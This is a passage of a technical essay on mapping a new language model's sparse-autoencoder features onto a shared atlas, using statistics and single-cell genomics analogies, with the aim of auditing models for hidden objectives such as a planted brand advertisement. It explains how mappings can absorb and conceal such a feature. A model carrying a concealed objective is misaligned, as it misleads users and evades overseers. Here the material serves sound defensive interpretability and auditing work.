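$$\lVert A_sT-A_c\rVert_F^2=\lVert A_s\rVert_F^2+\lVert A_c\rVert_F^2-2\,\mathrm{tr}(T^\top A_s^\top A_c)$$

Only the last term depends on $T$, so the best $T$ makes the trace as large as possible. The solution is $T=UV^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ come from the singular value decomposition $A_s^\top A_c=U\Sigma V^\top$. This decomposition pairs directions in the two spaces, and the diagonal entries of $\Sigma$ measure how strongly each pair varies together.

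Puri and colleagues write the error the other way round, as $A_s-A_cT^\top$. The two versions agree when both spaces have the same number of dimensions. When the atlas has more dimensions, this formula is exact only for the version above.

The solution keeps the pairing in $U$ and $V$ but discards $\Sigma$, the strength of the evidence for each pair. Suppose the new model has one direction for chess and one for knitting. The chess direction varies strongly with the atlas's chess entry, with a value of 0.9. The knitting direction has no counterpart and varies only very slightly with the entry for legal contracts, with a value of 0.02. If all other values are zero, then

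$$A_s^\top A_c=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0\\0&0.02\end{pmatrix},\qquad T=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The map now sends knitting to legal contracts with the same weight as it sends chess to chess. A rotation cannot drop a direction, so it must send any direction the atlas lacks to some other direction there. Users of this method could save $\Sigma$ and treat directions with small singular values as poorly supported. This follows from the algebra, but it would still need testing on known gaps.

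### What Atlas-Alignment measured

Puri and colleagues compared Procrustes with four other ways of relating a new model's features to the atlas. Three were the covariance between features and atlas entries, their correlation, and an unregularised linear regression. The fourth, a simplified version of Semantic Lens, describes a feature by the average atlas code of the sentences on which it is most active. The atlases were two Gemma Scope dictionaries, with about 16,000 and 65,000 entries, for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. The new models came from the GPT-2, Qwen, Ministral and Llama families.

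The first test used 100 randomly chosen atlas entries. For each entry, it ranked the 500,000 held-out sentences by how closely the new model's activations matched the translated concept, then checked whether the correct sentences, those that activated the atlas entry, came near the top. The results are reported as AUC and average precision. Average precision is calculated by finding, at each correct sentence, the share of sentences up to and including that one that are correct, then averaging these shares.

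The second test started from features of the new model. For each feature, it used the atlas codes of 20 sentences written to activate that feature as a query, and checked whether the map led back to the same feature. Mean reciprocal rank is 1 if the right feature always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. Mean probability is the average probability that a softmax assigns to the right feature. The table gives the results for layer 19 of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with the smaller atlas.

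| Method | AUC | Average precision | Mean reciprocal rank | Mean probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal Procrustes | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Covariance | 0.82 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Correlation | 0.82 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Semantic Lens | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Linear regression | 0.77 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Random | 0.50 | 0.046 | 0.015 | 0.002 |

Procrustes had the highest AUC and average precision for all the models tested. Its average precision ranged from 0.36 for GPT-2 to 0.49 for Ministral and this Llama layer. That is eight to eleven times the random value, so the map clearly preserves a good deal of meaning. But even at 0.49, roughly half of the sentences ranked at or above a typical correct one do not activate the atlas entry. The score is also an average over 100 entries, so it could come from a moderate match for all of them or from a close match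 for half and almost none for the rest.

The near-perfect retrieval result is easier to misread. Puri and colleagues kept only the 454 features that had reliable descriptions and whose test sentences activated them most strongly. The random scores in the table are what one would expect from choosing among 454 candidates, far fewer than the thousands of features in the layer. Every query also had a correct answer, because each began with a well-described feature in the new model.

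Neither test has a "none of these" outcome, and the probability cannot serve as one. The calculation standardises the similarities before applying the softmax, so the probabilities would be the same if every similarity were a hundred times smaller. The first test also starts only from atlas concepts and searches for them in the new model, so it would miss a concept that the new model has and the atlas lacks.

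### When the spaces differ in size

A less restrictive option is an affine map, which can stretch directions as well as rotate them and can add a constant shift. Chen and colleagues fitted such maps in both directions between a smaller and a larger model of the same family, with a penalty that encouraged each map to undo the other. They could then apply the smaller model's SAE to the larger model by mapping the larger model's activations into the smaller model's space, running the SAE, and mapping the result back.

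Transferring an SAE from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B in this way raised the FVU from 0.21 to 0.42. Part of the loss is unavoidable because the smaller model's activations have 2,304 dimensions and the larger model's have 3,584, so the transferred SAE can use at most 2,304 of them. A concept whose direction lies wholly in the remaining 1,280 has no effect on the atlas codes, so it would go unnoticed rather than be mislabeled.

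Features also differed in how well they transferred. To separate structural features, such as one for the last comma in a list, from semantic ones, such as one for food, Chen and colleagues changed the content of sentences but kept their structure, then checked which features stayed active. Between two GPT-2 models, structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either well or badly. The average quality of a map is therefore a poor guide to how well a particular semantic feature transfers, and a search for missing concepts should begin with the features that transfer badly.

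Kim and colleagues met the same limit when they attached OLMo 2 7B, whose activations have 4,096 dimensions, to their shared space of 3,072 dimensions. Given OLMo's representation of a passage, they could pick out another model's representation of the same passage from 3,600 candidates more than 99 percent of the time. But translating OLMo's activations into the shared space and back lost 27 percent of their variance. Matching a passage requires only enough information to distinguish it from the other candidates, so the matching score can be high even if many features are lost.

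### Ridge regression onto a fixed code

Another approach leaves the atlas codes as they are and fits only a decoder, which gives every atlas entry a direction in the new model. Let $H$ hold the new model's activations and $Z$ the atlas codes, with one row per token. Ridge regression finds the decoder $D$ that minimises

$$\lVert H-ZD^\top\rVert_F^2+\lambda\lVert D\rVert_F^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad D=H^\top Z\,(Z^\top Z+\lambda I)^{-1}$$

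The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, the second penalises long directions, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. The penalty is essential here because, without it, a regression with more entries than tokens can usually fit the training data perfectly and still be useless on new text. Wu and Che, who attach models in this way, fitted directions for 65,536 entries to 52,622 tokens.

A lack of regularisation probably also explains part of why linear regression did poorly in Atlas-Alignment. Its mean reciprocal rank was 0.85 with 10,000 sentences but fell to 0.03 with 500,000. This is likely because a larger sample brings in many entries that are active on only a few sentences, and an unpenalised regression can assign large, unreliable weights to them. Ognev and colleagues found that a well-tuned ridge regression reconstructed a model's activations better than Procrustes did. Procrustes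 has done well at ranking features, however, so the best map depends on the purpose.

Any of these linear maps may fail completely. Kim and colleagues first screened models by fitting a ridge map from each to a Llama model and testing whether the map could identify the matching text among 4,096. Each model scored either at least 90 percent or at most 5 percent, and they kept only the high scorers. Their results therefore come only from models already known to be compatible.

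### A trained encoder and decoder: SharedSAE

SharedSAE, the method of Ognev and colleagues, lets each model learn its own way into and out of the atlas. They trained one dictionary of 32,768 entries on Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. Each model has its own encoder and decoder. For every aligned token, training follows these steps:

1. Each encoder turns its model's activation into a strength for every entry.
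2. The program rescales the four sets of strengths to equal length, adds them, and selects the 128 entries with the highest totals. Half of the time, one randomly chosen model makes the selection alone.
3. Each decoder reconstructs its own model's activation from that model's strengths on the selected entries. It also has to reconstruct the activation from the other models' strengths, which pushes an entry to have the same role in all four.

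The rescaling in step 2 stops one model from dominating the total. Without it, Gemma accounted for 93 percent because its activations are far larger than the others'. Making the selection from one model alone prepares the dictionary for use on a single model.

An entry in this kind of atlas has a different direction in each model. It counts as one entry because all the models use it on the same texts. When each model selected entries on its own, the strength of a typical entry had a correlation of 0.785 between models, compared with 0.43 for the most similar features matched between separately trained SAEs.

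To see whether one label could serve all four models, Ognev and colleagues had a language model describe 100 sampled entries and scored how specific and unambiguous each description was, from 0 to 1. Only 10.6 percent of label-model pairs reached 0.9, their threshold for a clear label. Separate SAEs did no better, at 4.1 to 10.2 percent, so the weakness lies in automatic labelling, not in sharing the dictionary. About 17 percent of labels were clear in at least one model, and these averaged 0.85 across all four.

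A second test gave a more favourable result. They labelled 90 entries separately from each model's own examples, and for 88 of them the four labels named the same concept. However, they had selected these entries from those the models used widely and consistently. Clear labels transfer well, but most entries do not have a clear label, and matching a new feature to an entry without one explains little about the feature.

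To attach a new model, they freeze the original models' encoders and decoders and train only a new pair. The original models select the dictionary entries for half of the training, and the new model selects them for the other half. They tested this method by training the dictionary on three models and attaching the fourth. They compared the results with those from their own versions of the two simpler approaches. They also attached Qwen3.5 2B, which has a different architecture, and the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B. The table gives the variance each method explains as a share of the variance explained by an SAE trained specifically for the new model.

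| Method | Held-out Gemma 3 | Qwen3.5 | Instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear map into one of the original models and back | 0.692 | 0.670 | – |
| Decoder alone, on the original models' codes | 0.795 | 0.881 | – |
| New encoder and decoder | 0.984 | 0.972 | 1.006 |

### Why a score of 1.006 does not prove completeness

For the instruction-tuned Llama, the shared dictionary explains slightly more than the model's own SAE, with a score of 1.006. This means only that the two reconstructions are about equally good overall. It doesn't show that the atlas contains everything in the new model, because the model's own SAE is also incomplete.

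An overall score also gives little weight to rare features. If a feature is active on one token in 10,000 and accounts for 5 percent of the variance on that token, losing it completely would raise the FVU by about 0.000005. When Ognev and colleagues retrained their dictionary with different random seeds, the scores varied by up to 0.003, which is 600 times as much. They note that their averages underweight rare tokens. The comparison texts were also educational web pages, where features that instruction tuning adds for refusing requests or managing a conversation would seldom be active, so losing those features would barely change the score.

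A more basic problem is that a trained encoder can reuse an entry for something new. The new encoder starts without any information about what the entries mean, and for half of its training its own output determines which entries are active. If the new model has a knitting feature and the atlas does not, the encoder can learn to activate the "chess notation" entry on knitting patterns as well as on chess. The new decoder can then map that activity to approximately the knitting direction. This improves the reconstruction and shrinks the residual, but the entry is still labeled "chess notation".

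Ognev and colleagues have evidence that this does not happen on a large scale. In the attached Gemma model, the typical entry had a correlation of 0.785 with the original models, the same as in joint training, and 32 of its 50 strongest positions were the same. But these are medians over thousands of entries, and a few reused entries would not change them. An auditor could look for reused entries by listing the tokens on which an entry is strongly active in the new model but inactive in all the originals.

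If the attached model will be used alone, it is hard to avoid letting it select entries during training. Ognev and colleagues found that Qwen3.5, selecting entries by itself, reached 97 percent of the dedicated SAE's score when it had been trained this way and only 43 percent when it had not.

### How least squares absorbs a new feature

Even a decoder fitted to fixed codes can hide part of a missing concept. Let $y$ be the activation of a new feature and $z$ the strength of an atlas entry on the same tokens. Shift and scale both so that they have mean 0 and variance 1, and let $\rho$ be their correlation. Predicting $y$ as $bz$ leaves an average squared error of

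$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-bz)^2\big]=1-2b\rho+b^2$$

This is smallest at $b=\rho$, where it equals $1-\rho^2$. If the correlation is 0.8, the atlas entry explains 64 percent of the new feature's variance and leaves 36 percent in the residual, although the atlas has no entry for the concept. The new feature has been absorbed by the map. (Absorption in this sense is different from the fault inside a single SAE that Chanin and colleagues describe, where one feature takes over part of another.)

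The hidden advertisement for Lunaria Mousse shows how this affects a search. Suppose the atlas's dessert entry is active on 1,000 tokens, a small share of the fitting texts, and the new model's brand feature is active on 640 of these and nowhere else. Suppose also that each is either fully on (1) or off (0). The correlation between them is then about 0.8, and the best prediction gives the brand feature a strength of 0.64 on every dessert token. The residual is therefore only 0.36 on the 640 brand tokens, where the feature's real strength is 1, and −0.64 on the other 360, where the feature is off.

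The fitted map can absorb a new feature even when no single entry matches it closely. If ten entries are uncorrelated with each other and each has a correlation of 0.25 with the new feature, together they explain $10\times0.25^2$, or 62.5 percent, of its variance. A search for the nearest entry would find only a weak match, while the residual would contain only 37.5 percent of the feature's variance.

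A ridge penalty reduces absorption, but it also shrinks the directions of concepts that the atlas does contain, so more of those would end up in the residual too. In the example with one entry and a correlation of 0.8, a penalty that lowers the slope from 0.8 to 0.4 would leave 52 percent of the new feature's variance in the residual instead of 36 percent. Genomics has a related problem called overcorrection, in which aligning two datasets too strongly removes real biological differences.

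The better protection is to fit the decoder on texts where the new feature is inactive. If the brand never appears in the fitting texts, $y$ is constant there and the regression assigns none of it to the dessert entry. When the auditor applies the same decoder to conversations that mention the brand, the feature stays in the residual undiminished. This is why Wu and Che fitted their decoder on neutral text and searched for the hidden objectives elsewhere.

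Neutral text has two drawbacks. An auditor can remove only the material they already suspect, so ordinary web pages will still contain knitting patterns if nobody thought to remove them. Also, if the texts are too narrow, ridge regression gives a direction of exactly zero to every atlas entry that is never active in them. For example, if the decoder were fitted only on encyclopedia articles, the entry for polite refusals might get no direction, and refusals would then appear in the residual of every conversation that contains them and look like a new concept. The fitting texts should therefore be broad, apart from the suspected material, and the auditor should check that entries active in the audited conversations were also active during fitting.

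### Whose activations produce the atlas code

The choice of texts protects against absorption only if the new model's activations cannot change the codes. In Wu and Che's method, the reference models produce the code for each text, and the new model's activations are only the target of the regression. The code for a knitting pattern therefore contains only what the reference models compute from the pattern. Anything the new model adds can be absorbed only to the extent that it correlates with that code.

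With a rotation or a trained encoder, the code comes from the new model. The encoder's input includes the knitting direction, so the strength of one entry in the code can follow the knitting feature almost perfectly. In the formula above, this can push $\rho$ towards 1 and the remaining variance $1-\rho^2$ towards 0. Fitting on texts without knitting would prevent the encoder from being trained to do this, but an entry could still respond to knitting patterns later if its input direction happens to overlap with the knitting direction.

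When the held-out Gemma model was attached to the atlas, the trained encoder and decoder reconstructed its activations clearly better than the decoder alone, scoring 0.984 against 0.795. But the decoder alone had to predict Gemma's activations from other models' codes. Some of the 0.189 gap may be information that only Gemma has, and some may come from the poorer fit of a simpler map. The two scores don't show how much each contributes.

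Codes from the reference models require running the whole reference panel on every text in the audit. An active entry in these codes also shows only that the reference models detected the concept in the text, not that the new model represents it. A trained encoder is more practical and more accurate for everyday reading of a single model, but codes from the reference models are safer for finding what the atlas lacks, because the new model's own features cannot affect them.

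## Telling a failed mapping from a real difference

A feature that matches nothing in the atlas may represent a concept the atlas lacks, or the mapping may have failed in that part of the new model's activations. Biologists face the same ambiguity because of batch effects, which are technical differences between data from different laboratories. Software that removes too little of a batch effect leaves ordinary cells looking like a new type, while removing too much (overcorrection) merges new types into known ones.

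### How one method can make both errors

Mutual nearest neighbours (MNN) is a common correction method that works by matching cells across datasets:

1. For each query cell, the program finds the nearest reference cells, and for each reference cell, the nearest query cells.
2. It keeps the pairs in which each cell is among the other's nearest, and assumes that both cells have the same type.
3. It treats the difference between their positions as the local batch effect.
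4. It moves every query cell by a weighted average of the differences for nearby pairs.

In the invented example below, each cell has two coordinates and the program looks for one nearest neighbour. The batch effect adds 3 to the second coordinate of every query cell and also subtracts 3 from the first coordinate of query B cells only. The reference has CD14 monocytes and the query has CD16 monocytes, a similar but distinct type of white blood cell.

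| Query cells | Closest true relative in the reference | Position before | Correction | Position after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T cells | T cells at (0, 0) | (0, 3) | (0, −3) | (0, 0) |
| B cells | B cells at (5, 0) | (2, 3) | (0, −3) | (2, 0) |
| CD16 monocytes | CD14 monocytes at (20, 0) | (22, 3) | (−2, −3) | (20, 0) |

The query's B cells are nearest to the reference's T cells, but those T cells are nearer to the query's T cells, so the B cells have no mutual partner and receive the T cells' correction. They end up between the two known types, where an analyst could mistake them for a new type. The CD16 monocytes do have a mutual partner, because the reference contains nothing closer. The program therefore treats the real difference between the two monocyte types as part of the batch effect and removes it.

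Latent-variable methods can make the same two errors by a different route. One of them, scVI, trains a neural network to compress a cell's gene counts $x$ into a short vector $z$, then to reconstruct the counts from $z$ and the batch label $s$. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x,s)}\big[\log p(x\mid z,s)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x,s)\,\Vert\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second is a penalty that grows with the amount of information $z$ carries about the cell. The network receives the batch label separately, without penalty, so it minimizes the penalty by leaving batch differences out of $z$. But if all CD14 monocytes are in one batch and all CD16 monocytes are in the other, the label also reveals the monocyte's type. The network can then reconstruct the right genes without separating the two types in $z$, and they merge.

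Undercorrection is likely when the network's training data did not include the batch effect of the laboratory that produced the query. The network may then place ordinary cells in an unusual region of the space. *Exploring Query-to-Reference Mapping Challenges for Automated Single-Cell Atlas-Based Diagnostics* (Craighero, 2025) found that mapping worked well when the reference already represented the query's batch effects and mostly failed otherwise. Linear methods were more robust than scVI-type networks.

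### Correcting a difference that does not exist

Applying a correction method to data with nothing to correct can expose the artefacts it creates. In *Batch correction methods used in single-cell RNA sequencing analyses are often poorly calibrated*, Antonsson and Melsted (2025) tested eight correction programs this way on public datasets of human blood and gut cells and mouse brain and heart cells. They randomly assigned each cell to "batch A" or "batch B", ran the programs, and repeated the random split 25 times. Because the batches were fictitious, a good program should have left the data almost unchanged.

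The first test measured how far correction moved each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the ranking by distance. After correction with MNN, scVI or LIGER, a typical cell's 30 nearest neighbours included none of the original 30. Combat and Harmony moved the neighbours least.

They then compared groups of similar cells before and after correction, using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. On one blood dataset, Combat and Harmony scored 0.93 and 0.92, Seurat scored 0.82, and the other five programs scored considerably lower. For comparison, they also discarded half of the sequencing reads in one batch of each of two datasets. Combat and Harmony changed the groups less than this loss of data did on both datasets, and Seurat did so on one. The other five programs changed the groups more than the loss of data did.

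The third measure was the number of genes whose activity differs significantly between two cell types. For B cells and CD8 T cells, the original blood data gave 154 or 179 such genes, depending on the statistical model. After correction with MNN or Seurat there were more than 800, most of them artefacts. There were fewer artefacts when Antonsson and Melsted used the corrected data only to group the cells and tested for differences in the original counts. An auditor of language models could likewise use the map only to find candidates, then test them on the new model's own activations.

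Antonsson and Melsted recommended only one program, Harmony. They noticed that only Harmony reduces its correction where the batches already mix well locally, and its results worsened when they tried to switch this behaviour off.

However, a program that did nothing would get a perfect score on this test. ComBat did well on it even though earlier comparisons found it weaker at removing real batch effects. A random split also puts every cell type in both halves, so the test cannot show what happens when one dataset has a type that the other lacks.

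### When each dataset has cells the other lacks

Sousa, Smolander and colleagues (2025), in *Coralysis enables sensitive identification of imbalanced cell types and states in single-cell data*, tested that case on two samples of human blood cells, one resting and one stimulated with interferon. They removed CD14 monocytes and naive CD4 T cells from the resting sample, and CD16 monocytes and memory CD4 T cells from the stimulated one. Each sample then had two cell types that the other lacked, each closely related to a type in the other sample.

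They found that only their own program, Coralysis, clearly separated both pairs of related cell types. They had expected methods that match cells in a shared low-dimensional space to pair the relatives wrongly, and scVI to do better, but scVI also did poorly. In another ten tasks with missing, rare or balanced cell types, a faster version of MNN came second overall, while Harmony and scVI did poorly, although Harmony had been the best program on fictitious batches and MNN among the worst. A map that leaves identical data unchanged can still merge similar types, so an atlas needs tests for both.

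Coralysis does not solve the problem of forced labels either. When Sousa and colleagues removed one of six equally common cell types from a reference, Coralysis labelled 80 to 82 percent of query cells correctly. If every cell of the missing type receives a wrong label, the maximum is five sixths, or 83 percent.

Common measures of success can reward overcorrection. In *scDecorr*, Sanyal, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared integration methods on 216,611 immune cells measured with three versions of a sequencing chemistry. They scored how well cells from the three versions mixed, and separately scored overcorrection, which worsens as distinct cell types mix. They reversed the overcorrection score so that higher is better.

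| Method | Mixing of batches | Overcorrection score |
|---|---|---|
| trVAE | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| scDecorr | 0.25 | 0.82 |

The neural network trVAE mixed the batches best, but partly by merging naive CD4 T cells with naive CD8 T cells. All three batches contained all 18 cell types, so a method can overcorrect even when no types are missing. Computing the overcorrection score requires knowing the true cell types. An auditor has no equivalent labels for an unfamiliar model and needs a check that works without them.

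### MapQC: testing the map on controls

*Automated evaluation of single-cell reference atlas mappings* (Sikkema and colleagues, 2025) presents MapQC, a program that checks maps onto a reference using controls instead of true labels. It is designed for a common situation in medicine, in which a laboratory maps cells from both patients and healthy people onto a large healthy reference. The healthy query cells come from the same laboratory as the patients' cells, so they have the same batch effect but not the disease. If they land far from the healthy reference, the map has failed.

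The calculation runs after the mapping, when every cell has a position in a shared space:

1. The program picks a set of central cells and gathers the nearest cells around each into a neighbourhood. The smallest neighbourhood should be about the size of the smallest cell state of interest, which is 500 cells for the Human Lung Cell Atlas.
2. Within a neighbourhood, it groups the cells by sample, which usually means by person. With mapQC's default settings, a sample needs at least 10 cells to count, and a neighbourhood needs at least three such reference samples. If there are too few, the neighbourhood grows up to a set limit, and the program discards it if that does not help.
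3. It measures the distances between reference samples. These show how much healthy people normally differ in this kind of cell. It leaves out pairs from the same study, which would be too similar because one laboratory measured both.
4. It measures each query sample's distance to the reference and expresses it on the scale of the reference's own distances.
5. It combines the scores from all the neighbourhoods that contain a given query cell.

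The default distance in steps 3 and 4 is the energy distance, which compares two clouds of points $P$ and $Q$:

$$D(P,Q)=2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert p-q\rVert-\mathbb{E}\lVert p-p'\rVert-\mathbb{E}\lVert q-q'\rVert$$

Here $p$ and $p'$ are random cells from one sample, and $q$ and $q'$ are random cells from the other. The distance is 0 when the two clouds have the same distribution. If $d$ is a query sample's distance to the reference in a neighbourhood, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation expected from the reference samples, the score is

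$$s=\frac{d-\mu}{\sigma}$$

The project's description, *A metric for the evaluation of single-cell query-to-reference mappings*, counts a cell's score as high if it is above 2, which means the cell lies more than two standard deviations farther from the reference than healthy variation would predict. If the scores followed a normal distribution, about 2.3 percent would exceed 2 by chance.

Interpreting the patients' scores requires checking the query's controls first. High scores in the controls mean that batch effects remain, so the patients' scores for that kind of cell are not evidence of disease. Low scores in the controls and high scores in the patients suggest a disease-specific state, and show that the map has not removed everything distinctive about the query. If both are low, either the disease barely changes these cells or the map has overcorrected, and the scores alone cannot distinguish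 between the two.

The mapQC guide works through an example with connective-tissue and muscle cells from healthy lungs and from lungs with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease. Of the cells with a usable score, 3.1 percent of the healthy ones and 8.2 percent of the diseased ones scored above 2. The breakdown by cell type is more informative than these totals:

- Pericytes, which surround small blood vessels, and smooth muscle cells had high scores only in the patients. The scores were high in several patients, so one unusual sample could not explain them.
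- Stressed smooth muscle cells had high scores in the healthy controls too, so the guide advises leaving them out or treating them with caution.
- Mesothelial cells, which line the lung's surface, occurred only in the patients' samples. No control could test the map for them.

The mesothelial cells are the closest parallel to a wholly new concept. If a feature activates only on text about Lunaria Mousse, a control model without that objective has nothing comparable to map. The auditor can then judge the map only by how well it handles related text, such as other desserts and advertisements.

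The scores also depend on the settings. In a longer mapQC tutorial on the same lung data, query cells outnumbered reference cells by about eight to one, and many neighbourhoods contained too few reference samples.

| Largest neighbourhood allowed | Neighbourhoods kept | Healthy cells above 2 | Diseased cells above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 cells | 20% | 7.7% | 7.6% |
| 5,000 cells | 59% | 2.6% | 6.2% |

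The totals show no sign of the disease with the lower limit, but with the higher one, diseased cells exceed the cut-off more than twice as often as healthy cells. However, larger neighbourhoods can hide rare states, and the stressed smooth muscle cells no longer stood out in the second run. Researchers should report both the scores and how many neighbourhoods they had to discard.

Sikkema and colleagues tested MapQC on lung data and on samples of the uterine lining from patients with Asherman syndrome, which involves scarring of the uterus. It separated successful from failed maps, and only the maps it passed led to correct identification of disease-specific changes. In posts about the work, Sikkema (2025) showed a failed map in which query and reference cells appeared well mixed on a UMAP, a two-dimensional plot biologists commonly use to inspect such data. A plot showing a new model's features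 well mixed with atlas entries would be equally weak evidence of a successful mapping.

### Choosing a control model

The simplest control for an atlas is a model that should contain nothing new. Genomics has a direct precedent. *MCProj* (2023) describes a program for mapping cells onto an atlas of human bone marrow, and tests it by removing each of eight donors from the atlas in turn and mapping that donor's cells back onto the rest. The program wrongly flagged only 0.15 percent of the metacells (small groups of nearly identical cells) and matched the rest.

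The equivalent test for language models is to train the atlas without one reference model, attach that model as if it were new, and count how many of its features appear to be missing from the atlas. Ognev and colleagues did the first two steps with Gemma 3, but used the result to measure reconstruction. Using the test to estimate the rate of false novelty is a proposal by analogy.

A held-out reference model is an imperfect control because it does not share the new model's tokenizer, size or training history. MapQC's controls are useful because they were processed in the same laboratory as the patients' cells. The closest equivalent here is a second version of the new model that lacks the suspected concept. For a fine-tuned model, this could be the base model or, better, a copy fine-tuned in the same way on harmless data. If a feature is unmatched in the new model and its counterpart in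 the second version is equally unmatched, the suspected concept cannot be the cause. The mapping may have failed for that feature, or the atlas may lack something that both versions have.

The atlas is still useful when a sibling model is available. Dann, Cujba and colleagues (2023), in *Precise identification of cell states altered in disease using healthy single-cell references*, found that using only an atlas or only matched controls produced false positives. They got the best results by using the atlas to define a shared space and comparing diseased cells with the controls in that space. By analogy, the atlas would supply the labels and coordinates, and an auditor would call a difference specific to the new model only after comparing that model with its sibling.

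For a test that needs fewer resources, researchers could split the comparison texts into two random halves, attach the same model once with each half, and compare the lists of missing features. Because the model is the same, any differences between the lists come from the procedure. Paulo and Belrose used the same logic when they compared random seeds, but they tested dictionaries, not maps onto an atlas.

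### Comparing distances region by region

MapQC's central idea also applies here. Some kinds of text produce larger differences between models than others, so a single cut-off would flag the wrong regions. A region could be a group of related texts, such as recipes or program code. Two models share no axes, so researchers have to measure the distance between them through the atlas, for example by the FVU after attachment. They would hold out each reference model in turn, attach it to the atlas, and compute the mean and standard deviation of the FVUs in each region. They would then score the new model against those figures. The values below are invented.

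| Region | FVU of four held-out reference models | FVU of control (score) | FVU of new model (score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 0.30, 0.32, 0.34, 0.36 | 0.34 (0.4) | 0.40 (2.7) |
| Program code | 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50 | 0.42 (0.5) | 0.45 (0.8) |

The new model's FVU is higher on code (0.45) than on recipes (0.40), but the reference models vary so much on code that 0.45 is unremarkable. On recipes, 0.40 is well outside the reference models' range and the control fits normally, so the auditor should look for a missing concept in the recipes.

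This score is a proposal by analogy, and its main weakness is the small number of reference models. MapQC assumes a large reference that covers most of the healthy population, and its documentation does not recommend it for a reference built from one or a few studies. Wu and Che's atlas has five models, and Ognev and colleagues' has four. Suppose the FVUs in a region follow a normal distribution and the new model's FVU comes from that same distribution. If the mean and standard deviation are estimated from only four models, the new model will score above 2 about 9 percent of the time, which means about nine false alarms over 100 regions. Models from the same family make this worse, because they resemble each other and shrink the apparent spread. Each family should be treated as MapQC treats a study, with no comparisons between its members.

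Regions also have to be narrow, because losing one rare feature barely changes the FVU over a broad collection of texts, as the calculations for attachment showed. But a narrow region contains fewer tokens, so its scores are noisier.

### Comparing a stricter map with a looser one

If a feature goes unmatched under only one kind of map, the choice of map may be the cause. Researchers can check this by mapping the model onto the atlas twice, once with a strict map and once with a looser one. The strict map could be a rotation or a ridge regression with a strong penalty. The looser one could be a regression with a weak penalty or a trained encoder and decoder.

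A strict map may miss concepts that both models have, making them look new, while a loose map may match a new concept to an existing atlas entry and mislabel it. If a feature matches only under the loose map, either error is possible, and the control model helps to determine which one occurred.

| Strict map | Loose map | Control in the same region, strict map | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
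| No match | No match | Fits well | The atlas lacks a concept |
| No match | Match | Fits well | The loose map may have absorbed a new concept |
| No match | Match | Fits badly | The strict map is too rigid here |
| No match | No match | Fits badly | The dictionary has a gap, or both maps failed |

An auditor should keep the features in the first two rows as candidates. Requiring a feature to survive both maps would discard the second row, where a hidden objective that closely resembles an existing entry would probably fall.

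Results from genomics suggest that a flexible mapping method can hide many real differences. *MCProj* uses a strict correction, a single multiplying factor for each gene, because a technical bias in capturing a gene's RNA should be the same in every cell type. In tests that removed a whole cell type from the reference, it rejected most matches for 10 of the 19 types. scArches and Seurat, which are more flexible, flagged only 0.59 and 0.34 percent of the removed cells as new, with cut-offs chosen to leave 0.15 percent of known cells unlabelled. The programs also differ in other ways, so the whole gap cannot be attributed to strictness.

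Puri et al. and Ognev et al. each compared the average performance of stricter and looser maps on language models. Following individual unmatched features from one map to another has so far only been proposed.

Running several maps also lets an auditor pick the one that produces the most striking discovery. Sikkema reports that remapping a lung dataset with different settings revealed altered smooth muscle cells that the first map had missed, and that the change also appeared in other studies. Choosing the settings by how well the controls fit, before looking at which features of the new model remain unmatched, guards against picking a map for its results.

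## Deciding when to refuse the nearest label

Even when a map fits the control models well, every feature of the new model has a nearest atlas entry, so the auditor needs a rule for withholding labels from poor matches. A lenient rule leaves false labels in place, such as "chess notation" on the knitting feature, while a strict rule produces false novelty, where the auditor reports features as missing from the atlas when they are in it.

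### Fixed cut-offs

The simplest rule is a fixed cut-off on similarity. The program scmap compares each query profile with a typical profile for each reference cell type, and leaves the query profile unassigned if the highest similarity is 0.7 or below. *Hyperdynamic microtubule-based structural changes in Monocyte-Derived-Neuronal-like cells from patients with schizophrenia* kept that value.

This number does not come with an error rate, and the meaning of a similarity of 0.7 depends on the genes and the noise in the data. The same problem occurs with language models, so Leask and colleagues used different cut-offs for GPT-2 and Gemma dictionaries.

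Software can also choose the cut-off from the data. *Cell-type annotation with accurate unseen cell-type identification using multiple references* gives each cell an uncertainty score and fits between one and five normal distributions to the scores. If one distribution fits best, every cell keeps its label. Otherwise, the program rejects the labels of cells in the group with the highest average uncertainty and in any other group that averages 0.6 or more. The cut-off adapts to each dataset, but the most uncertain group may just be the noisiest cells of a known type.

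### Chow's rule, and why confidence is not enough

Chow's rule, a classic result in pattern recognition, derives the cut-off from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Suppose a label is correct with probability $p$, a wrong label costs $C_e$ and a refusal costs $C_r$. Giving the label has an expected cost of $(1-p)C_e$, so refusing is cheaper when

$$p < 1-\frac{C_r}{C_e}$$

If reading an unlabelled feature by hand takes 10 minutes and a wrong label wastes 100, the auditor should refuse every label with a probability below 0.9. If a wrong label could hide a planted objective, the loss from a wrong label, $C_e$, is far larger and the cut-off moves close to 1.

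The rule works only if the probabilities are accurate. *Uncertainty-aware single-cell annotation with a hierarchical reject option* (Theunissen, Mortier and colleagues, 2024) applied a rule of this form to three standard classifiers on five datasets. At the same cut-off, the classifiers refused very different shares of cells, because some produce more extreme probabilities than others. The paper recommends plotting accuracy and refusals against the cut-off for every new use.

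For a missing concept, even accurate probabilities are misleading, because they assume that the item belongs to one of the known types. Let $f_i(x)$ be how readily type $i$ produces a profile like $x$, and $\pi_i$ the share of items that belong to type $i$. With $K$ known types, the probability of type $i$ is

$$P(i\mid x,\ \text{one of the } K\text{ types})=\frac{\pi_i f_i(x)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\pi_j f_j(x)}$$

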